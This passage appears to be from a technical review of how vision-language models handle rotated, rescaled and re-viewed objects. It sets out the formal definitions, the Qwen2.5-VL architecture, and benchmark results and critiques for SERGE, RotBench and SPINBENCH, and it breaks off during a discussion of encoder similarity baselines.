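# Mechanistic tests of rotation-, scale- and viewpoint-invariant object representations in vision-language models

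## What it means for an object representation to survive rotation, scaling or a new viewpoint

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It usually joins a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of vectors, to a language model, which turns those vectors and the user's words into a reply. A VLM may answer "mug" whether a photograph shows the mug upright, upside down, very small or from behind. Mechanistic tests of invariance examine the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for a given input, to find where in the network that stability arises. These tests may also show that the internal representation is not stable at all, since the model can give the same answer even when the vectors change a great deal from one picture to the next.

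### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be an image, t a transformation such as a half-turn, and f the function that maps an image to a vector at some point in the network. The representation f is invariant to t if, for every image x,

f(t(x)) = f(x).

It is equivariant if

f(t(x)) = M(t) f(x),

where M(t) is a map that depends on the transformation and is the same for all images. Invariance is the special case in which M(t) leaves the vector alone. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, use these definitions with an approximate equality, which is the realistic version for a trained network. They also ask that M(t) be simple, for instance linear. Without that condition the definition is nearly empty: if f loses no information, some M(t) always exists, because one can undo f, transform the image and apply f again. Any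 lossless scrambling of the pixels would then count as equivariant.

A toy example shows how a representation can be both equivariant and partly invariant. Suppose f maps a picture of a mug at angle θ to three numbers, (c, cos θ, sin θ), where c is a code for that particular mug. A half-turn changes the vector to (c, −cos θ, −sin θ). The whole vector is equivariant, and its first number is invariant. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and may likewise encode a stable identity in some directions and a recoverable angle in others, so whether it counts as invariant depends on which directions one measures.

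Invariance alone is also not enough, since a function that returns zero for every image is invariant to everything but useless. In *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex*, Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2015) therefore require that an object's vector be unique to that object and move by no more than a small ε when the object transforms. A given ε is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the vectors of different objects lie.

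### Why a new viewpoint is a different kind of change

In-plane rotation turns the flat image. Rotating a square image by 90°, 180° or 270° rearranges its pixels without changing their values. Other angles require interpolation between pixels and leave blank corners that can reveal the angle. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated photographs, paintings and drawings of objects only by multiples of 90°. They used finer steps only for characters on a plain white background, where blank corners do not show. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) rotated photographs in 1° steps and cropped them to the centre to remove the blank areas.

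Scaling resamples the same pixels. Qiu and colleagues shrank characters to as little as a tenth of their size and filled the rest of the canvas with white to keep its size constant. Shrinking an image of a mug removes detail, and at a small enough size the mug becomes a blur, but it doesn't reveal any part of the mug that was hidden before.

A viewpoint change can hide some of an object's surfaces and reveal others. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) study this in *Rotated, but How Far?*, using turntable photographs of products, with 72 views of each at 5° intervals. They define object rotation as a turn about the object's vertical axis while the camera stays still. Turning a mug by 180° this way hides the logo on its front and reveals a blank or differently printed surface, so rearranging the pixels of the front view cannot produce the back view. Papers use "rotation" both for this and for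 rotating the image itself, so it is worth checking which one an experiment applied.

The formal definition needs an adjustment for changes of viewpoint, because the new image is no longer a function of the old one. If x(o, v) is the image of object o from viewpoint v, view invariance requires that f(x(o, v)) = f(x(o, w)) for any two viewpoints v and w. Suppose mugs A and B have different logos on the front but identical backs. A perfectly view-invariant f would map each mug's front and back to the same vector. Since the two backs produce the same image, the two fronts would also share a vector, and f would confuse mugs that anyone can tell apart from the front. No network can therefore combine perfect view invariance with perfect discrimination for such objects.

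Leibo and colleagues, who study the visual cortex, give a further reason why the flat transformations are easier. A detector can store a template at every in-plane angle, compare the image with each copy and keep only the highest score. Turning the image then changes which copy matches best, but not the highest score. Almost any template will work, so tolerance learned on one set of objects carries over to all others. Rotation in depth, however, changes each object's outline according to its three-dimensional shape. On their account, tolerance to it is only approximate for an object seen once, and it transfers only among objects of similar shape. For example, tolerance learned from some mugs transfers to a new mug, but much less well to staplers.

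### From pixels to answer

Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a VLM from Alibaba that many of the experiments use. The 7-billion-parameter version first resizes the image so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch becomes a vector, and rotary position embedding supplies its row and column ("rotary" does not refer to rotating the image). At this stage, the representation is not yet invariant to rotation or scaling. In the inverted picture, the mug's rim lies in patches at the bottom, and the contents of each patch are upside down. Scaling changes the number of patches the mug covers. A mug that fills a 448-pixel square spans 32 patches from side to side, and at a tenth of the size it spans about three.

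The vision encoder then passes the patch vectors through 32 layers. In each layer, attention updates each patch's vector using the vectors of other patches. To save computation, 28 layers restrict attention to windows of at most 8 by 8 patches, and only four apply it across the whole image. The patches showing the handle and the far rim of a large mug can therefore interact directly only in those four layers, while a tiny mug may fit inside one window.

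This design does not guarantee invariance. Qiu and colleagues note that convolutional networks, an older type of image model, are equivariant to shifts by construction, but vision transformers are not. Any invariance has to come from training, and the training objective affects what the encoder keeps. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* that training an encoder only to predict category labels favors discarding pose, whereas training it to match images with captions somewhat favors keeping pose, because captions may mention orientation.

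Training can also produce a shallower kind of tolerance. *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision* distinguishes intrinsic invariance, which belongs to the representation and extends to new objects, from example-based invariance, which needs only enough memory and enough past views. A network trained on thousands of mugs at odd angles could learn to link each view to "mug" separately.

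The connector then converts the encoder's vectors into inputs for the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, it joins the vectors of four adjacent patches end to end and passes them through a small two-layer network to produce one visual token, a vector that the language model receives in place of a word. Each of the four positions in the joined vector has its own weights, and turning the picture upside down puts the same four pieces of mug in different positions. Even if the encoder's vector for each piece is stable, some of that stability could be lost here.

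Other VLMs differ at each of these steps. *Counting Circuits* (2026) lists a different encoder for the newer Qwen3-VL. The older LLaVA-1.5 uses the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe how LLaVA-1.5 crops an image to a square, resizes it and always produces 576 visual tokens. Enlarging the whole image therefore makes little difference to LLaVA-1.5, but it gives Qwen2.5-VL more tokens because that model works close to the original resolution. Shrinking the mug within a fixed canvas affects both models.

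The language model receives the visual tokens followed by the text. In each layer it updates the vector at every token by addition:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output,

where the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. Because everything adds up, any component can influence any later one, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) accordingly treats the model as a graph with components for nodes. A mug's orientation could thus travel to the last layer even if no component on the way uses it.

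Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from one token's stream to another's. It computes weights that determine which tokens to draw on, and applies a fixed matrix that determines what to copy from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, which suggests one way for invariance to arise inside the language model. The weights could select the mug's tokens wherever they lie on the grid, while the matrix copies the same identity information each time. Elhage and colleagues' worked examples are toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, so whether a full-sized VLM contains such a head is an empirical question.

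Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the visual tokens run row by row from the top. When the mug is upright, the tokens for its base can therefore attend to those for its rim, but not vice versa. Inverting the image reverses this dependence.

At the end, the readout multiplies the last token's final vector by a matrix to give every possible next word a score, or logit. The answer stays "mug" as long as that word has the highest logit, so the final vector may differ considerably between the upright and the inverted picture.

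Neo and colleagues tested where the language model in LLaVA-1.5 gets its information about objects. They replaced selected visual tokens with an average token and counted how often the model stopped mentioning an object it had previously named. Replacing the object's own tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens, removed the object from 72% of the descriptions, compared with 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens. They also blocked attention from the object tokens to the last token. Accuracy on questions about objects fell to 82% of its normal level when the block covered the middle-to-late layers, but did not fall when it covered the early ones. The photographs were not rotated, but the results suggest that when a mug is turned or moved, the language model has to locate the information about it in different tokens.

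### Naming, matching and reporting

Experiments on invariance ask models to do three different things. Take an upright photograph of a mug as the reference and add a second picture:

| Second picture | Naming: what is it? | Matching: is it the same mug? | Reporting: what changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upside down | a mug | yes | turned 180° in the plane |
| Small | a mug | yes | shrunk to a tenth |
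| From behind | a mug | yes | turned 180° about its vertical axis |

The correct answers for naming and matching are the same in every row, and only the correct report varies. A perfectly invariant code that still distinguishes objects is therefore ideal for naming and matching. Naming requires less than matching, since a code that gave all mugs the same vector could be used to name them but not to distinguish one mug from another.

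A perfectly invariant code f makes it impossible to report how an object was transformed. For any readout h that takes the vectors of both pictures, h(f(x), f(t(x))) = h(f(x), f(x)), so the output doesn't depend on the transformation t. The readout must give the same answer for every angle, so with nine equally frequent angles, as in one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, it is right one time in nine. It can't even answer their simplest question, whether the object has rotated at all, because an invariant code gives a turned pair and an unturned pair the same vectors.

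Recovering the angle is impossible only when invariance is perfect. If the toy code is instead (c, ε cos θ, ε sin θ) with a very small ε, the vector hardly changes as the mug turns, but a readout that magnifies the last two numbers can recover the angle. Two views can therefore have very similar representations that a readout can still tell apart.

Mirror images complicate matching. Mason and colleagues tested whether encoders could tell a rotated object from its mirror image, and argue that a completely rotation-invariant representation would be a handicap because it discards orientation. But a representation could ignore rotation and still encode handedness, as long as it was not also invariant to reflection. In practice the two invariances may be hard to separate, because several of the encoders they tested were trained with random horizontal flips.

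People can also be able to name an object but unable to report its orientation. The review *Interpreting the orientation of objects* describes a patient known as Z., whose case the ophthalmologist Friedrich Best reported in 1917. After damage to both sides of the brain, Z. recognised upside-down objects easily but could not say which way a hand was pointing or distinguish "n" from "u".

### Behavioural and mechanistic tests

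A behavioural test measures a model's answer to an image and a prompt, which depends on the encoder, connector, language model and readout together. If the model names all four pictures of the mug correctly, the encoder may have produced nearly the same vector each time, or it may have produced four different vectors that later layers map to one word. If the model cannot report an angle, the angle may be missing from its activations or present and unused. A mechanistic test can separate these cases. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's frozen activations as input, on the vector from which the model computes its answer. On a question with the options small, medium and large rotation, the probe scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models' own answers, on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100. Some information about the angle had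 therefore reached the last layer, but the models had not used it. A probe cannot show that a model relies on the information the probe finds. Showing that requires an intervention such as activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another and measures whether the answer changes.

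## Behavioural tests: what models answer when objects are rotated, resized or turned

Outside researchers can run behavioural tests even on closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose activations they cannot inspect. But a score depends on the question as well as on perception. A model may deny that two views show the same mug because it does not recognise the mug as the same, or because it answers "No" to almost any question of that form.

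### Is one picture a rotation of the other?

Qiu and colleagues built the SERGE benchmark to compare pictures rich in meaning with bare shapes. It contains 1,623 handwritten characters, one example of each, from the 50 scripts in the Omniglot collection. It also has the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters, once in Times New Roman and once in handwriting. The remaining 800 images come from the PACS collection, with 200 each of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They show dogs, elephants, giraffes, horses, people, guitars and houses.

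Each test item is a pair of images. The second is a transformed copy of either the first (a matching pair) or some other image (a non-matching pair). For rotation, the prompt was "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?", with an instruction to answer Yes or No. The model must therefore judge both whether the content is the same and whether a rotation relates the two images. Rotations ranged from 10° to 90° in steps of 10° for characters, and were 90°, 180° and 270° for PACS images.

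The main comparison covers six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and four open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The newest, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so all six are older than the current frontier models. The table gives each model's true positive rate (the percentage of matching pairs it accepted), followed by its true negative rate (the percentage of non-matching pairs it rejected).

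| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Times New Roman | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.8 / 100 | 4.5 / 100 | 2.1 / 100 | 2.0 / 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.3 / 100 | 14.5 / 100 | 5.3 / 100 | 13.6 / 94.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.5 / 100 | 0.8 / 100 | 0.2 / 100 | 2.1 / 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.2 / 100 | 5.7 / 100 | 31.6 / 100 | 13.5 / 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 / 100 | 84.8 / 99.7 | 53.4 / 95.1 | 70.2 / 80.9 |
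| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 85.3 / 100 | 73.2 / 99.8 | 78.6 / 100 | 55.1 / 98.7 |

Nine people who judged 60 pairs of characters from five of the scripts made no mistakes and took under three seconds per pair on average.

Every model except Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepted almost nothing, did better on photographs than on sketches. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising what a picture shows and have little grasp of shape itself. They also examined the reasoning Gemini-2.5-Pro writes before answering. The model named a rotated "C" before confirming the rotation, but worked through the strokes of an unfamiliar Gujarati character.

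The results for characters fit this account less well. GPT-5.2 accepted 70% of the matching Omniglot pairs but only 53% of those in Times New Roman and 39% of those in English handwriting. It also accepted more of the non-matching Omniglot pairs, so some of that difference reflects a greater tendency to answer Yes. But Gemini-2.5-Pro also did worst on English handwriting, accepting 37% of the matching pairs. Both models' training data must have included vast numbers of English letters, so unfamiliar shapes cannot explain the low scores on English handwriting.

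### What lies behind a score of 59.42%

On photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 100% at naming the object and 59.42% at judging rotation. Neither score by itself supports the conclusion that the model recognises objects well but has a weak grasp of geometry.

SERGE has equally many matching and non-matching pairs, so accuracy is the average of the two rates:

accuracy = (18.83% + 100%) / 2 = 59.42%.

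With 200 photographs and three angles, there are 600 matching pairs, and 18.83% of the 600 is 113. The model therefore answered "Yes" 113 times in 1,200 and was right each time. Always answering "No" would score 50%.

The model may have detected matches that it wrongly rejected. Let s be the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", so the model answers Yes when s is above zero. Suppose s ran from −4 to 1 for matching pairs and from −9 to −5 for non-matching ones. A cutoff at −4.5 would sort every pair correctly, but with the cutoff at zero the model would reject most of the matching pairs. Alternatively, s could be about the same for the 487 rejected matching pairs as for the non-matching pairs, and moving the cutoff would then help little. The answers would be the same in both cases, so we would need the logits to distinguish them. The 113 correct acceptances and zero false ones establish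 only that some information about the match reaches the answer.

The perfect true negative rate is not very informative either. A rotated copy of a different photograph usually differs from the first photograph in color and layout too, so it is easy to reject.

In the naming test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B received the upright and rotated images together, with the prompt "Identify the main object in these images" and the seven PACS categories as options. It could answer from the upright image alone, so its score of 100% doesn't show that it can recognise a guitar lying on its side. The same problem affects a yes/no version of the question, on which it scored 98.75%. A test of naming under rotation would need to compare accuracy on the rotated image alone with accuracy on the upright image alone.

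The gap between naming and judging rotation is also not universal. GPT-5.2 scored 100% and 99.5% on the same photographs.

### Answer bias

The Qwen models tend to answer No, but other models tend to answer Yes. Qiu and colleagues also tested InternVL3.5-8B, which accepted every matching pair in Times New Roman but rejected only 16% of the non-matching ones. Idefics2, another open model, accepted 99% of the matching pairs in Tengwar, the script Tolkien invented, but rejected none of the non-matching ones. Their accuracies were 58% and 50%, close to the 51% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Times New Roman. Accuracy alone therefore does not distinguish Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which errs mostly by rejecting matching pairs, from the other two, which err mostly by accepting non-matching ones.

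To measure how much the wording matters, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B two alternatives to the original question. Asking "Are these two images rotated versions of each other?" made little difference, but a multiple-choice version made a large one. Its options were (A) the same character, with one image rotated, or (B) different characters.

| Characters | Original: true positives / true negatives | Multiple choice: true positives / true negatives | Accuracy |
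|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman | 6.0 / 99.2 | 81.0 / 100 | 52.6 → 90.5 |
| English handwriting | 32.1 / 90.4 | 99.4 / 53.9 | 61.2 → 76.6 |
| Omniglot | 13.5 / 94.9 | 88.8 / 39.1 | 52.0 → 65.3 |

Qiu and colleagues interpret this as the model trading one kind of error for another without robustly understanding rotation. That fairly describes much of the change on Omniglot, but it is wrong for Times New Roman, where the model accepted 75 percentage points more of the matching pairs and no more of the non-matching ones. The model could evidently match rotated printed letters all along, but this did not show under the original question. "Same character" is option A in the prompt as printed, so a preference for the first option could explain part of the rise on the other two sets. Swapping the options would show whether it does.

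The wording of the prompt hardly changed Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers. On Omniglot it accepted 55%, 55% and 51% of the matching pairs under the three prompts and rejected about 99% of the non-matching pairs each time. The researchers conclude that it has no response bias and that its failures are geometric. I don't think the data establish the second conclusion, because a fixed, overly strict cutoff for accepting a match would also produce errors that are just as lopsided under every wording.

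Examples in the prompt had mixed effects. In one condition the model first saw two labelled pairs of characters, one matching and one not. In another it saw grids showing a character at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. These are the results for Malayalam, again as true positive and true negative rates:

| Model | No examples | Two labelled pairs | Rotation grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
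| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6.4 / 97.9 | 51.1 / 66.0 | 12.8 / 91.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 2.1 / 100 | 72.3 / 78.7 | 87.2 / 23.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0 / 93.6 | 85.1 / 91.5 | 97.9 / 72.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 38.3 / 100 | 34.0 / 97.9 | 48.9 / 93.6 |

With the grids, Qwen3-VL-30B mostly switched its answers from No to Yes, and the average of its two rates rose only from 51% to 55%. Two labelled pairs raised GPT-5.2's average from 64% to 88%, and it lost only two points on the non-matching pairs. The same examples slightly hurt Gemini-2.5-Pro. These results come from one script, which is a small sample, but GPT-5.2 also improved by a wide margin on the five other scripts in this comparison.

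The most striking change came from fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues trained the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but not its vision encoder, on 3,729 sketches with descriptions such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog". The training data contained no rotated pairs. On 200 new sketches, the true positive rate for rotation rose from 12.7% to 81.5%, while the true negative rate stayed at 100%. The starting figure varies between their experiments but never comes near 81%. Because the encoder was frozen, its output must already have contained enough information to match most of these pairs. The researchers' explanation is that learning to name sketches gave the language model access to their geometry. A lower threshold for saying Yes would have the same effect if the model already separated matching from non-matching pairs well, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is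 right.

### Identical and shrunken pairs

SERGE also includes pairs of identical images, which serve as a control. Five of the six models accepted at least 99% of these pairs in every set. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accepted 84.5% of the identical pairs for sketches, 53.5% for cartoons, 5.5% for paintings and 7% for photographs.

A lack of invariance cannot explain these rejections, because the two images are identical and so produce identical encoder vectors. The fault must arise later, when the language model compares the images or answers the question. The identity prompt printed in the paper, "Are these the same characters?", suits photographs badly and may account for part of the problem. The model accepted more rotated photographs (18.8%) than identical ones (7%), so its low score on the rotation task is poor evidence of how it handles rotation.

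The control is also useful for interpreting the scale results. Here the prompt told the model to decide whether two images show the same character and to ignore differences in size. The second character had 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 times its original size. All six models scored above 95% on English letters, printed or handwritten, but between 74% and 83% on Omniglot. Comparing the true positive rates with those for identical pairs gives a rough estimate of what the shrinking itself cost:

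| Model | Identical Omniglot pairs accepted | Rescaled Omniglot pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 99.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 66.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 75.0% |

Rescaling lowered scores by 19 to 45 points for five models, but by only one point for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because it already rejected more than a third of the identical pairs. The estimate is rough because the two prompts differ.

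Lost detail does not fully explain the weakness on Omniglot, because the two Qwen2.5-VL models did worse on Omniglot than on English letters at every size, including 0.9. The intricacy of a script also explains little, since its correlation with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was only −0.18. Familiarity with the script fits these results better than it fit the rotation results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 71% of rescaled Greek characters but 4% of Braille ones.

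Qiu and colleagues conclude that rotation is harder for these models than scaling, which may be right, but their prompts for the two were not equivalent. The scaling prompt asked whether the characters were the same and explicitly allowed the model to ignore size, whereas the rotation prompt asked whether turning one image would produce the other. A change of wording took Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 6% to 81% on rotated printed letters, so a fair comparison would need the same question for both transformations.

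### Naming a transformed object on its own

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed models one image at a time in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, which avoids the problem with SERGE's naming prompt. Their benchmark, V2R-Bench, varies an object's position, size, orientation and background. They tested 21 models on two basic tasks. In one, the prompt was "Identify the object in the image", with 90 possible classes. In the other, the model reported which of eight directions an arrow pointed in.

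The object task tests naming. The arrow task tests reporting, because turning an arrow changes the correct answer.

When orientation varied, GPT-4o named 29.8% of objects correctly and Molmo-7B-D 26.2%, while 18 of the 21 models scored below 10%. GPT-4o identified 77.2% of the arrow directions. Its object-naming score was between 27% and 32% whichever property varied. Several differences from SERGE, where naming was near-perfect, could explain the low scores, including the larger number of classes, the absence of an upright reference and the small size of many objects. The main results include no score for a large, upright, centred object, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to rotation.

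Fan and colleagues also report a robustness score, which is easy to misread because a model can score highly while being almost always wrong. One component is consistency, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's performance across the variations. A model that is wrong at all four of a picture's orientations has a standard deviation of zero and so a perfect consistency of 1, just as a function that returns zero for every image is perfectly invariant. A model with accuracies of 100%, 100%, 100% and 60% has a standard deviation of 0.17 and a consistency of only 0.83, although it is far more accurate. The score also includes a language model's rating and the similarity between the tested model's outputs. Phi3-Vision received a combined score of 100 out of 100 for objects under changes of orientation, with an accuracy of 1.8%.

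Individual values in their results also warrant caution. For 15 of the 21 models, object accuracy is identical under changes of orientation and changes of background. Qwen2-VL-7B and Molmo-7B-D share seven of their eight robustness values.

LLaVA's accuracy rose with object size until the object covered about a hundredth of the image, or a tenth of its width and height, and then levelled off. In a comparison of seven models, all recognised arrows better near the edges of the image than in the middle, though for some the difference was slight. Llama-3.2-11B, for instance, scored 35.9% near the edges and 27.2% in the middle. Errors also depended on direction, and two older models, Fuyu and BLIP, were strongly biased towards the answer "left".

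### Reporting the rotation of an image

Some tests ask only for the rotation angle, not the object's identity. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses 350 everyday photographs, portraits and landscapes, each cropped to a square and rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° counter-clockwise. The model receives one image and chooses among the four angles, listed in shuffled order. It must report the angle without a reference image, so the task requires recognising which way up the scene belongs.

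The researchers removed images that look much the same at every angle, such as a tabletop seen from above. Three people then judged a set of 50 harder images. On this set the percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
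| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |

All five models recognised upright images, and all except Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised most upside-down ones. None was reliable on images turned on their side. Still, all five models' answers varied with the angle, so some information about orientation must reach them.

A high score at one angle can come from giving one answer by default, as in SERGE, where that answer was "No". Niu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the sideways images and asked whether each had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. Neither model distinguished the two directions. GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 counter-clockwise images, an accuracy of 83%, and for 259 of the 300 clockwise ones. (These counts come from the paper's table; the text gives a slightly different figure.) Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave that answer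 for 270 and 277, respectively.

In terms of the previous section's toy code, (c, cos θ, sin θ), GPT-4o's errors could arise if its answers depended on cos θ but not on sin θ. Upright and inverted images would then be easy to tell apart, because their cosines are 1 and −1, but images at 90° and 270° would look the same, because both have a cosine of 0. According to Niu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B separates sideways images from the rest, then defaults to 90° for the sideways ones and to 0° for the others. A code containing only cos 2θ would do this. Both explanations are guesses based on the models' answers, and testing them would require access to the activations. GPT-5 fits neither pattern neatly. It was much better at telling clockwise from counter-clockwise when that was the only question, but in the four-way task it also confused sideways images with upright and inverted ones.

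A voting method uses the angles that a model recognises well. It turns the image by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asks for the angle each time, subtracts the added turn and takes the majority answer. If the image starts at 270°, a further 90° makes it upright, and the correct answer of 0° minus 90° gives 270°, since angles wrap around at 360°. A further 270° leaves it upside down, and 180° minus 270° also gives 270°. With voting, GPT-4o's accuracy at 270° rose from 21% to 86%, and it scored at least 80% at every angle, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 52% and 56%. The method needs four queries per image and a known list of possible angles. It works around the default answers and doesn't teach the model to recognise a sideways image directly.

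Captions, object outlines and depth maps brought no consistent gain. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down images to about 80%, but its scores at 90° and 270° kept swinging during training, one rising as the other fell. Niu and colleagues suggest that the vision encoder may not represent the difference between these two rotations well. A model that merely changed its default answer for sideways images would also be expected to show these swings.

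### Turning the object in depth

SERGE and RotBench transform flat images, while *SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tests changes of viewpoint, with 2,739 questions in 51 tasks. Its pictures include household products photographed every 5° around a full turn, 20 cars seen from all sides, 100 human faces in eight poses, and computer-generated tabletop scenes. All rotations are about a vertical axis, and the benchmark excludes highly symmetrical products because their rotation would be ambiguous.

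Two of the seven task groups correspond to abilities distinguished here, and none tests naming. Identity matching tests whether a model can match views. The model sees three or four pictures of cars from different sides and picks the one that shows a different car. This format avoids a bias towards Yes or No, but a model could still favour a particular letter, and a difference in colour might give the answer away. Dynamic rotation tests reporting. The model sees an object before and after a turn and has to say whether it turned clockwise or counter-clockwise as seen from above. Mental rotation and perspective taking go further, because the model has to work out what an object or scene would look like after a turn it has not seen.

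Zhang and colleagues tested 43 models and found poor understanding of rotation and a strong egocentric bias: the models tend to answer from the viewer's position even when the question concerns someone else's. The face tasks are designed to expose this bias. When a person turns towards their own left, a viewer facing them sees a turn to the right, so the correct answer depends on whose perspective the question specifies. A model may therefore answer wrongly because it used the wrong perspective, not because it failed to detect the turn. People scored 91.2% overall. The time they took on a task correlated strongly with the models' accuracy on it, which the researchers take as a sign that people and models find some of the same things difficult.

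The benchmark also checks for answer bias. For questions about the layout of a scene, the researchers swap the objects, asking whether the mug is in front of the cube and then whether the cube is in front of the mug. A model that always picks "in front" gets one right and one wrong, so its preference doesn't help its score. They found that models were often inconsistent under such changes. Yes/no matching tests could include a similar check by asking about each pair both whether the objects are the same and whether they are different.

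*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models report orientation on a larger scale, with 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 67 kinds of object. Some questions show two images and ask whether the object has rotated between them or, in a finer version, by how many degrees. Others ask about a single image, such as which way a car is facing. The best results among 24 models were 54.2% on the coarse questions and 45.0% on the fine ones, averaged over all question types. Accuracy was about 30% lower on tasks that involve a rotation than on tasks that only require the object's current pose. Every question includes the option "Cannot be determined", which is correct for objects without a clear front, such as a ball. This option makes the test fairer to a model that cannot tell, but a model could also overuse it.

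## Measuring how far representations move when the image is transformed

The simplest internal test examines the vision encoder on its own, without the language model. Researchers encode an image and a transformed copy, then compare the two vectors, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in u and v, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Repeating the comparison at several rotation angles shows how quickly the representation moves as the image turns, and repeating it at several layers shows where in the network that movement grows or shrinks. The test uses no prompt and no Yes or No answer, so it avoids the answer biases that complicate behavioural scores.

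An encoder produces a vector for every patch, so researchers usually combine these into one vector per image before comparing images, and the way they combine them can affect the result. Suppose four patches have the vectors a, b, c and d, and moving a mug in the image changes the order to d, a, b, c. The average stays the same, so the test would show perfect invariance. But the language model receives a separate token for each patch, so its input has changed.

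### Four encoders and a rotated character

Qiu and colleagues ran this test on characters from Omniglot, Times New Roman and English handwriting. They compared four encoders:

| Encoder | Source of the single vector | Numbers in the vector |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | class token | 768 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | class token | 1,024 |
| SigLIP-SO400M-384 | attention pooling | 1,152 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | mean of the final vision tokens | 3,584 |

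The class token is an extra token that gathers information about the whole image, and attention pooling combines the patch vectors using learned weights. SigLIP and CLIP were trained to match images with captions, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone. Idefics2 uses SigLIP and LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, but only the Qwen encoder was tested in the form it takes inside a finished VLM.

The pooled vectors differ slightly from what a VLM's language model receives. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, passes on the patch vectors and drops the class token. The Qwen vector also differs from the others because its 3,584 numbers match the width of the language model's vectors, whereas the encoder's own layers use 1,280. Qiu and colleagues therefore probably averaged the connector's output, which would mean their "encoder" result for Qwen already includes any effect of the connector.

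In all four encoders, similarity fell as rotation increased, though it stayed high up to about 30°. It dropped most in DINOv2, particularly on Times New Roman, and stayed relatively high at larger angles in SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Similarity declined fairly steadily for English characters, but for the Omniglot scripts it sometimes rose again as the angle increased.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears to retain the invariance and that the model loses it once the language decoder is involved. Whether the similarities support this conclusion depends on how similar the encoder's vectors are for two different characters.

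### Why similarity needs a baseline

Vectors from the same encoder often share a large component, whatever the images show. Suppose that each image's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, at right angles to each other. If the individual parts of two images are also at right angles, the vectors have only the shared part in common, yet their cosine similarity is 0.9. A similarity of 0.9 between an upright mug and an inverted one would then be no higher than the similarity between a mug and a stapler.

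This problem is especially likely with pictures of characters because most of each image is the same white background. Averaging over all the tokens, as Qiu and colleagues did for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, makes the blank patches contribute a large share of the final vector.

A corrected score compares the similarity between two versions of the same object with the similarity between different objects:

corrected score = (same-object similarity − different-object similarity) / (1 − different-object similarity).

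A score of 1 means the transformation left the vector's direction unchanged. A score of 0 means that the transformed copy is no closer to the original than another object is. Take two invented encoders:

| | Same object | Different objects | Corrected score |
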